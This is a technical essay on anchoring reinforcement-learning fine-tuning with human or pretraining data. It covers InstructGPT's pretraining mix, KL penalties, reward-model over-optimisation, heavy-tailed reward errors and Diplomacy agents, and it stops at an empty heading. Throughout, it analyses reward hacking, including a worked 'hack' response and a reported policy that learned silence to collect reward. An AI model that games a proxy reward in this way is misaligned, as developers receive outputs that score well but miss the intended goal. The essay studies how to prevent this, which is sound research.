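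An imitation loss can also restore behaviour that RL alone can't. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score (a logit) per response, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. RL changes the score of y in proportion to π(y)(r(y) − r̄), and the imitation loss changes it in proportion to γ(q(y) − π(y)). For the hack at γ = 0.5, these terms are +0.30 and −0.30, so they cancel. If A's probability had fallen almost to zero, the policy would hardly ever sample A, so the RL term for A would be almost zero however good A was, but the imitation term would still be 0.30.

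### Prompts that the data leave out

The calculation above assumes that D contains human responses to the prompt. The anchor term doesn't include prompts that are absent from D, so if the policy could set its behaviour on every prompt independently, the optimum on those prompts would be to produce the hack with probability 100%, whatever the value of γ.

Neural networks cannot set their behaviour on each prompt independently, because all prompts share the same parameters. When a small anchor step of size η trains the policy on response y to prompt x, the log-probability of another response y′ to another prompt x′ changes by roughly

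$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the human example also supports good behaviour on the new prompt. If they are at right angles, the example has no effect there, and if they point in opposite directions, it does harm. Protection outside the dataset therefore depends on generalisation, and raising γ only strengthens whatever effect the example already has, good or bad. The late collapse in Lu and colleagues' translation game may be an example of poor generalisation, since their anchor data came from TED talks and their task used image captions.

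The dataset can also have gaps in its coverage of prompts it includes. The policy learns to predict each human token from the human tokens before it, which makes it less likely to diverge from the human responses. But once a response diverges, the dataset no longer contains a matching context, and what the policy writes next again depends on generalisation. Long responses and multi-step tasks have many more points where this can happen.

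### How InstructGPT used pretraining text

OpenAI relied heavily on this kind of generalisation when it introduced the method for large language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked model outputs, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict the rankings. PPO then trained each policy on customers' prompts. The anchor was a random sample of GPT-3's pretraining data, mostly text from the internet, rather than the contractors' demonstrations.

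The team added it because the plain PPO models had become worse at several standard tasks. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over passages (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
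| HellaSwag, common-sense completion (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

PPO alone lowered the model's translation score by a third, and mixing in pretraining text reversed about three quarters of that drop. The mixing barely changed contractors' preferences for the model's answers. This is good evidence that mixing in pretraining text reduces forgetting, though the benchmarks don't test for reward hacking.

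The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53, the SFT model 15.79, plain PPO 13.08 and PPO with pretraining text 15.23. But the SFT model matched GPT-3 when the prompt included examples, so it could probably still do the task but no longer gave the terse answers the benchmark expects by default. A low zero-shot score can therefore reflect a change of style rather than forgetting, and it is worth checking which before raising the anchor weight.

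Ouyang and colleagues set the pretraining weight γ to 27.8 and the KL weight β to 0.02, and used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode. Over a run of 256,000 episodes, the policy trained on about two million pretraining examples. They tuned γ on the smallest model, where any value of 20 or more reversed the performance drops on DROP and SQuAD. Larger values reduced the reward on held-out prompts, but human ratings barely changed with the exact setting. A γ of 27.8 then worked at all three model sizes. As the three-response example shows, this value depends on the scale of their rewards and losses, so copying it into another run isn't justified.

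They set the quantity of anchor data separately from its weight, γ. More data at the same γ gives a less noisy gradient. With four pretraining examples per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during the run. Thirty-two gave better human ratings in preliminary experiments but multiplied the training time. They compromised on eight, which still doubled the training time compared with PPO alone. The mix also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of the two smaller models above a certain learning rate diverged.

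**Raising the KL penalty instead.** The team also tested a simpler option, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They set γ to zero and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model, in place of the model at the start of PPO, gave similar results. The KL penalty probably fell short because it compares the two models on responses to customer prompts, while pretraining text covers a far wider range of material. Luo and colleagues later made the same point about measuring drift on old tasks.

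The KL penalty was still needed after pretraining text was added. Human ratings were best at a β of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and at 2. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, and the poor ratings at a β of 0 suggest that the pretraining text did not limit it.

The benefit of the mix also faded during training. In runs of 512,000 episodes with three random seeds, the smallest model's DROP and SQuAD scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them. This kind of anchor slows forgetting but may not stop it.

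### What pretraining text and demonstrations each protect

If γ were very large, the reward would stop mattering and the policy would become a model of the anchor dataset. It would move towards GPT-3 with pretraining text and towards the SFT model with demonstrations. A smaller γ pulls the policy in the same directions, so we can compare the datasets by the scores of those two models, which show roughly what each anchor would preserve and undo.

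Pretraining text protects breadth. GPT-3 was better than the SFT model at translation, reading comprehension and common-sense completion in the table above, and an anchor made of the contractors' demonstrations would have had little to offer there. But the same pull restores GPT-3's faults. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common myths, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often answers were both true and informative:

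| Model size | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 19.3% | 26.7% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 18.6% | 25.3% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

Mixing in pretraining text removed most of RL's improvement in truthfulness for the smallest model and about an eighth of it for the largest. The paper's headline claim about avoiding the alignment tax is fair for the benchmarks it names, but the truthfulness scores show a drawback of the method. RL had improved truthfulness by moving the policy away from patterns in internet text, and training on pretraining text moved it partway back.

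Demonstrations preserve the model's habits of following the instruction, answering in a suitable format and stopping when the answer is complete. Raw web text contains few examples of this behavior. But an anchor of demonstrations would probably have held back the gain in truthfulness too, since the SFT models were hardly better than GPT-3 on this test.

Demonstration datasets are also much smaller than pretraining datasets. A developer can draw millions of pretraining passages without repeating one, whereas OpenAI had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Its SFT models began to overfit after one pass through them, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations, although further passes still improved human ratings. Repeating a small set throughout a long RL run could lead the policy to memorise the answers. The imitation loss would then be very low but do little to prevent drift on other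 prompts.

Open replications often could not use the original pretraining data, because it was unavailable for the models they started from. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used SFT data in this term instead. It started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction examples with answers written by an OpenAI model. The paper studies the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and its experiments do not isolate the effect of the anchor. Substituting SFT data changes the term's meaning considerably, because a machine-written instruction set has no particular connection to the breadth of knowledge that OpenAI was trying to preserve. Even so, code and papers often still call the term the "PTX loss", after OpenAI's PPO-ptx.

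### From Kimi K2 to mixed training

The best-known later use in a production model is in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025. Moonshot trained the model with RL on many kinds of task at once, including mathematics, programming, safety and creative writing. It added a PTX loss on hand-selected, high-quality examples to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and overfitting to the limited range of RL tasks. Moonshot credited the loss with substantially improving generalisation across domains, but its account of the loss does not include the loss's weight, the dataset's size or a comparison with a run without it.

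The hand-selected PTX examples may also not be human-written. In Kimi K2's supervised stage, earlier Moonshot models wrote candidate responses, and human or model judges filtered them. If the PTX examples came from the same source, people chose the anchor data but did not write most of it. Such data could still be useful, since selection passes on human judgement about quality, but it would not preserve human ways of writing.

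The PTX loss was unusually important in this recipe. There was no frozen reference model, and the penalty applied only to distance from the previous policy, so the PTX loss on the fixed dataset was the only term pulling the policy towards something that stayed the same throughout the run.

Moonshot may not have kept the PTX loss for its next model. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives an RL objective that again penalises movement away from the previous policy, and now also switches off gradients for tokens whose probabilities have changed too much. Its description of RL includes no PTX loss. To address reward hacking, the team used several alternative scoring rubrics so that the policy could not overfit to one. The loss's absence from the formula alone would be weak evidence, because Kimi K2's main formula also omitted it and Moonshot described it separately. Dropping it would fit a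 pattern Lambert sees in most additions of this sort, which developers introduce to stabilise one setup and remove in the next generation.

Researchers have also used the same loss term to help the policy learn a new task. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) traces methods that combine expert demonstrations with RL for reasoning models back to InstructGPT's mix. One of them, CHORD, uses demonstrations as extra guidance and changes their weight during training. SASR shifts between SFT and GRPO according to gradient size and how far the policy has moved. The demonstrations in these methods usually show how to do the new task, so a rise in task accuracy shows that the policy learned from them but is not evidence that they prevented drift.

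Song and colleagues take the idea furthest by removing the boundary between training stages. They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and 510 million tokens of worked puzzle solutions. In the conventional version, the model finished training on both datasets before RL began. In the mixed version, they added the puzzle solutions during the last part of pretraining and kept them in the data throughout RL. With the same total compute, the mixed version was more accurate and solved more puzzles at least once in 16 attempts. In wider experiments, they also found that mixed training can preserve broader abilities.

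The puzzle solutions came from an automatic solver, not from people. They also demonstrated the basic operations that the RL puzzles combined in new ways, so the gains in accuracy and puzzles solved came from teaching the model these operations as well as from anchoring it. Because the rewards came from a verifier, there was little reason to expect reward hacking.

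## Penalising distance from a reference model instead

Unlike an imitation loss, which needs the anchor data throughout the run, a KL penalty needs only a frozen reference model. If that model learned from human demonstrations, the penalty still pulls the policy towards human behaviour, but also towards whatever the model learned wrongly.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Setting γ to zero in the earlier objective leaves, for a single prompt,

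$$\max_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)-\mu=0$$

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

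When the training objective is the reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and the best policy as the updated belief.

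*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives the exact cost of falling short. If J(π) is the penalised objective, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

RL with a KL penalty therefore minimises the reverse KL to a target distribution, the reweighted reference, so the policy can drop some of the target's responses with little penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that a forward KL would keep them but would require samples from the target, which are intractable to obtain. When the target is human behaviour, an anchor dataset provides such samples.

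### The three responses again

With the same three responses and rewards as before, the reference model might give the good answer A a probability of 0.60, the hack B 0.01 and the human answer C 0.39. At β = 0.5, the weights are 4.43 for A, 0.01 × e⁴ ≈ 0.55 for B and 0.39 for C, so the hack gets about 10% of the probability.

| Response | Proxy reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
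|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 28.8% | 0.3% |
| B (hack) | 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 10.2% | 71.1% | 99.7% |
| C | 0 | 39% | 18.6% | 7.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The hack overtakes A once β falls below 1/ln 60, or about 0.24. In general, a response that the reference model finds k times less likely than another needs a reward lead of β ln k to draw level. At OpenAI's β of 0.02 for InstructGPT, a response a million times rarer than a good answer would need a lead of only 0.28. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) turns this into a general bound. If the top-scoring strategy has a share ν in the reference and leads every other by at least Δ, its share at the optimum is at least

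$$\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}}$$

For the hack at β = 0.1, that is 99.6%.

The imitation loss eliminates the hack at a large enough γ, while a KL penalty only makes it rarer. The imitation loss also preserves some of C. Under a KL penalty, the share of a low-scoring human response shrinks exponentially as its reward falls further below the others, so C has almost vanished at β = 0.2.

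If the hack earned 1, the same as A, the optimum would keep it at one sixtieth of A's probability for any β. With a pass-or-fail verifier, the exact optimum therefore doesn't raise an exploit's probability relative to correct answers, but it doesn't remove the exploit either. Good answers that the reference model rarely gives also stay rare relative to other correct answers, which *SAGE* (2026) identifies as a limit on exploration.

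A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability at the optimum, however high its reward. This guarantee is weak in practice because language models give every string at least a tiny probability.

### Where each method acts

To apply the penalty, the trainer samples a response from the policy and subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from its reward. This works for any RL prompt, including prompts that no human has answered. It also works partway through a response that no longer resembles anything a person would write, where an imitation loss has no matching data. However, as Luo and colleagues argued, the penalty cannot measure drift on prompts outside the RL run.

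The penalty is also poor at bringing back lost behaviour. Suppose the policy now produces the hack almost every time and A only once in a million responses. In the earlier softmax model with β = 0.5, the combined reward and penalty raise A's logit at a rate of about 0.000008, while the imitation loss with γ = 0.5 raises it at 0.30.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that several common ways of writing the penalty as a loss do not produce the intended gradient. For example, if the trainer averages log(π/π_ref) over sampled responses and differentiates the average while treating the samples as fixed, the expected gradient is zero. A popular lower-variance estimate, used in the same way, gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). The same β may therefore have different effects in different codebases.

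### Over-optimisation with and without the penalty

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. The policies started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on InstructGPT's human demonstrations, so the reference model was derived from human data even though the preference data were machine-made.

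They trained the policies with PPO against a proxy and tracked the gold score. It rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The exponential makes the safe distance hard to predict from a rough fit. If a/b is 3.3 instead of 3, the KL at the peak is 1.8 times as large.

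Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, with the policy and proxy both at 1.2 billion parameters. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A penalty made the run settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to their hyperparameters.

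This seems to conflict with InstructGPT, where human ratings were poor without a KL penalty. Both findings make sense if the penalty helped by stopping the policy at a good distance from the reference model in a run of fixed length. Someone who can measure the true reward at each checkpoint could then get the same result by choosing the best one. Otherwise, a penalty is a reasonable way to limit the distance, though choosing β still requires evidence about where the true reward peaks.

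*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the KL penalty with other remedies. RL without regularisation usually improved only modestly on the SFT policy. A KL penalty did reasonably well, and periodically resetting its reference to the current policy sometimes did better. The most consistent method penalised the size of the reward's gradient, which favours policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters do. Its lead was largest when the reward model was weak and protection was most needed.

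How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but only about doubles the KL that they can support, and raises the gain by a factor of about 1.4. The formula fitted the peak gold scores well, although plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues tested it by selecting and reweighting samples from a fixed model, including reweighting by exp(r/β)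 as in the optimum above, and have yet to test it on human preferences or a trained policy.

Penalising distance from the reference model does not correct the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" because the policy still maximises the same faulty score, only within a smaller region. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a similar point about verifiers, that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but does not control the direction of the change.

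### Forgetting, and the alternative of averaging models

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared KL penalties with a much simpler remedy for forgetting. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with a chatbot. They then used RL to make it more helpful and harmless, and measured forgetting on reading comprehension, common-sense questions and French–English translation.

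Their remedy was to average the parameters of the models before and after RL:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Here θ₀ is the model before RL, θ is the model after it, and α sets their proportions in the average. In PPO runs with KL weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging the models kept far more of the old abilities for the same reward. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that raising β did not restore InstructGPT's benchmark scores.

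Averaging also did better than mixing in pretraining text on two of the three kinds of test, but worse on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues mixed in up to about 400 million tokens of pretraining text, four times the amount of RL data, but only 0.03% of the original 1.2 trillion tokens. They suggest that such a small sample barely represented some abilities.

Averaging needs no data and takes place after training, so anyone who has kept the starting checkpoint can quickly try several values of α. That makes it a sensible baseline for any anchor meant to prevent forgetting. The comparison doesn't show whether averaging limits reward hacking, because the measure of success was the reward itself.

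### When a few responses have enormous rewards

A small KL can still allow a very large increase in reward if the reward has extreme outliers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

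$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }s>0$$

The argument runs as follows. Choose a very high threshold t, and let the new policy exceed it with probability c/t while otherwise behaving like the reference. Those responses add at least about c to the average proxy reward, because each one is worth more than t. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}$$

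With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the cost stays constant. To illustrate, we set c = 10 and compare a heavy tail, Pr(X > t) = 1/t², with a light one, Pr(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ. Costs are in nats, the natural-log units of KL.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
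|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, a policy that behaves like the reference model 99.999% of the time can have a huge average reward, even though its true reward is about the same as the reference model's. The closed-form optimum also fails because Z is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

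Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. This is reassuring, but independence is a strong assumption. Errors in a reward model often depend on the kind of response. For example, a length bonus raises the scores of long answers whether they are good or bad.

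The proof shows that bad policies exist within a small KL, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both keep growing. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model scores that were close to normally distributed. A search for high-scoring nonsense found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the KL by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

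So this problem probably isn't what limits KL penalties today. It can't arise with a pass-or-fail verifier, because its reward is bounded, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation limits the influence of outliers. I worry more about rewards taken directly from real-world outcomes, such as revenue or views, which often have extreme outliers. Capping these rewards is a simpler fix than raising β.

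### When the reference model is a guess about people

A reference model fitted to human data only approximates the people who produced it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a capable policy can exploit the difference. They start from the fact that small KL divergences from the people to the reference and from the policy to the reference don't guarantee a small one from the policy to the people. Suppose people never take some action, the reference model gives it a 1% chance, and the policy copies the reference exactly. The KL from the people to the reference is 0.01 and the KL from the policy to the reference is zero, but the KL from the policy to the people is infinite. Fitting the reference to human data keeps only the first of these divergences small.

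The main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of how people behave and gives shorter explanations more weight.

1. Take any explanation h that fits the human data. Construct h′, which matches h until some event E that has never happened, and from then on takes whatever actions maximise the reward.
2. If h′ takes Δ more bits to write down than h, its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of h.
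3. Because E has never happened, h and h′ have made identical predictions. No amount of past data can change their relative weight.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour at least a 2^−Δ share of its probability. A policy that switches to this behaviour pays at most Δ bits of KL in total, however long it continues.
5. "Maximise the reward" is a short instruction, and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Δ can therefore be small.

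If Δ were 30 bits, a lifetime budget of 21 nats would let the policy abandon human behaviour permanently. More human data helps very little, because it only makes the remaining unprecedented events slightly more complicated to describe.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An RL policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the policy's architecture limited the total KL divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

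With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence was a safe way to collect reward. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of it. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

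Ten nats of KL is enough to make an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 nearly certain, and the researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. When they lengthened the episodes without raising the KL budget, silence did not become less frequent. Spread over 256 tokens, 20 nats is only 0.08 per token, which could look harmless on a training chart. Tracking the total KL per episode as well as the average per token is therefore useful for long responses.

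The experiment supports step 4, since the policy found a simple behaviour that it could continue with little penalty. It doesn't test step 5, because the simplicity of silence didn't come from its earning the most reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Steps 2 and 3 describe an ideal reasoner, and nobody knows how much probability a real network assigns to "people behave normally until E". The argument also doesn't favour an imitation loss, since a fixed dataset has no examples from after E either.

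Their proposed remedy is a more cautious reference model. It combines several plausible models of the demonstrator by giving each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models put an action at 2%, 0.1% and 0%, the reference gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to asking a human for help. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a policy that stays close to this reference is guaranteed to be at least as close to the demonstrator. No one yet knows how to compute this reference for a large model.

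### A frozen imitation policy in games

InstructGPT's KL penalty used human data indirectly, because its reference model was trained on the contractors' demonstrations. Games are a cleaner test of penalising distance from a model of human behaviour, because researchers have large records of human play and the reward is the game's actual result. Any drift therefore comes from learning to play with other machines rather than from a faulty reward model.

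Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first applied the idea to search, the looking ahead that a program does before each move. Their algorithm, piKL, subtracts λ times the KL from a frozen imitation policy τ from each player's expected score. It repeatedly updates the probability of each action a:

$$\pi(a)\propto\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)+\lambda\log\tau(a)}{\kappa+\lambda}\right)$$

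Q(a) is the action's average value so far, and κ is a temperature that shrinks as the search continues. When κ reaches zero, the formula becomes τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), which is the optimum derived above with λ in place of β.

No-press Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players need each other's support to advance but can't exchange messages, so they have to cooperate through their moves. In this game, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With a weaker penalty (λ = 0.001), it scored higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves better.

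In chess, a related search method predicted the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999 with 54.3% accuracy, up from 53.2%. Its implicit penalty used the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then built piKL into self-play RL, keeping the human imitation policy fixed throughout training. The agents were called Diplodocus. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six humans, who did not know which player was the agent. An even split of the points would give each player 14.3%.

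| Agent | Use of human data | Average score (± standard error) | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | fixed imitation anchor, stronger | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | fixed imitation anchor, weaker | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | trained to beat near-copies of the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | none | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues note that the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is within the margin of error. The gap was much wider in games against a mixed group of other programs, where the Diplodocus agents scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%.

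DNVI is the most relevant comparison for drift because it began from human imitation but trained without a penalty. Its play moved away from human play as training went on, so starting from human data was not enough to prevent drift. Diplodocus-High improved its score and still predicted human moves well. But DNVI didn't play in the human tournament, so there is no direct measure of how much the penalty helped against people.

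The winning agents' own moves were only weakly anchored after the first turn. During search, the agents assumed that players had a range of λ values up to 0.1, but they then chose their own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that weight, a move a thousand times rarer than another in human play needs an advantage of only 0.0007 in expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make up for its rarity. At λ = 0.1 it would need 0.69. The anchor mainly kept the simulated opponents human-like, so that the agent learned to do well among people. Lewis and colleagues had frozen their negotiator's partner for a similar reason, but a plain imitation partner was too easy to exploit. Diplodocus trained with partners that were competent as well as human-like.

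### How much RL a set of demonstrations can save

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives a theoretical account of the same recipe: fit an imitation policy to N expert demonstrations, freeze it and run RL with a KL penalty towards it. Let V be the true expected reward. Suppose the expert is within ε_E of the best possible value and the RL stage comes within ε_RL of the best penalised value. Then

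$$V(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}})\ \ge\ V(\pi_{\mathrm{E}})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{E}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$$

Here π_RL is the final policy, π_E the expert and π_BC the imitation policy. The inequality holds because the expert is one of the policies RL optimises over, so the final policy's penalised value can't be more than ε_RL below the expert's. The total shortfall from the best possible policy is therefore at most ε_E + ε_RL, plus λ times the KL divergence from the expert to the imitation policy.

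That KL shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so twice as many demonstrations can support twice the penalty without increasing the error. A stronger penalty makes the RL problem easier. For problems with S states, A actions and H steps, the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best value is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^6S^3A^2}{N\varepsilon^2}$$

With N demonstrations, the bound on the number of RL episodes scales as 1/(Nε²), so doubling the demonstrations halves it. The known bounds without demonstrations scale as 1/ε².

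This guarantee depends on the KL from the expert to the imitation policy, which fitting the demonstrations reduces. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with the KL from the final policy to the expert, which fitting does not control. The two results are compatible because the first assumes that RL maximises the true reward, so a departure from the expert that scores well does no harm. A good imitation policy can therefore make RL more efficient without making a faulty reward safe.

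*Demonstration-Regularized RL* also covers rewards learned from preferences, with the same dependence on N, provided that the preferences fit the assumed model and the preference and demonstration datasets are both large enough. But if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a demonstration set of the required size already makes the imitation policy nearly optimal, and RL on the learned reward adds nothing. The theory also assumes a near-optimal expert, whereas the contractors and game players who produce real anchor datasets often perform well below that level, which is usually the reason for running RL.

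## What fixed human data do to reward hacking

A good imitation policy does not make a faulty reward safe, but fixed data can also act on an RL run more directly. Researchers have added a loss on fixed data to the RL objective, used demonstrations to set a target for the reward, and used a few supervised steps to decide which parameter changes to allow. Any of these could reduce hacking just by limiting how much the policy changes, which stopping early would do with less compute. A fall in hacking is therefore hard to interpret without measuring true performance. Much of the fixed data came from models rather than people.

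### A loss on real videos instead of a KL penalty

The largest experiment is in video generation. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used over a million GPU hours to train NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 diffusion models, which have 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. Diffusion models learn by predicting the random noise added to a video, and they make a new video by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. In RL, each removal step is an action, and the reward depends on the finished video.

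Their method, DDRL, has no KL penalty. It adds the ordinary diffusion loss on a video from a fixed dataset to the RL loss:

$$L=\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2-A\,\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{t+1},c),\qquad A=\frac{r-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\beta\,\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here c is the prompt, x̃_t is the dataset video with noise ε added, ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise, and x_t is a partly denoised video that the policy generated. The first term is the diffusion version of an imitation loss. Apart from how it weights the denoising steps, it is a forward KL from the data to the policy.

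The anchor data were high-quality videos of people, robots, driving and physical processes, taken from the dataset NVIDIA had already used to fine-tune the model. Each run used at most 8,000 videos.

Ye and colleagues distrust the usual KL penalty because it compares the policy with the reference model on partly denoised videos that the policy has produced. As training increases the policy's reward, these videos stop resembling anything in the reference model's training data. There is then no reason to expect the reference model's predictions to be sensible, so matching them doesn't show that a video is normal. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large change in the finished video.

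To test this, they trained with a β of 0.1, ten times the value in their main comparison. The KL levelled off halfway through the run, yet the later videos still developed unrealistic noise textures. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher exploited its reference model in a similar way.

Ye and colleagues also prove that a version of their objective has the optimum

$$\pi^*(y\mid c)\propto\pi_D(y\mid c)\,e^{r(y,c)/\beta}$$

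This is the optimum under a KL penalty with the data distribution in place of the reference model. The proof replaces the reward with −exp(−(r − Z)/β), where Z is a kind of average reward. This quantity never rises above zero, however high the reward, so an output that is absent from the data has zero probability at the optimum. But the experiments tested a weaker safeguard than the one in the theorem, because the team left the transformation out of the code to keep rewards comparable with the baselines. Without it, the optimum takes the form derived for the three-response example, in which a hack still has some probability if its reward is far enough above the average.

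### What the voters preferred

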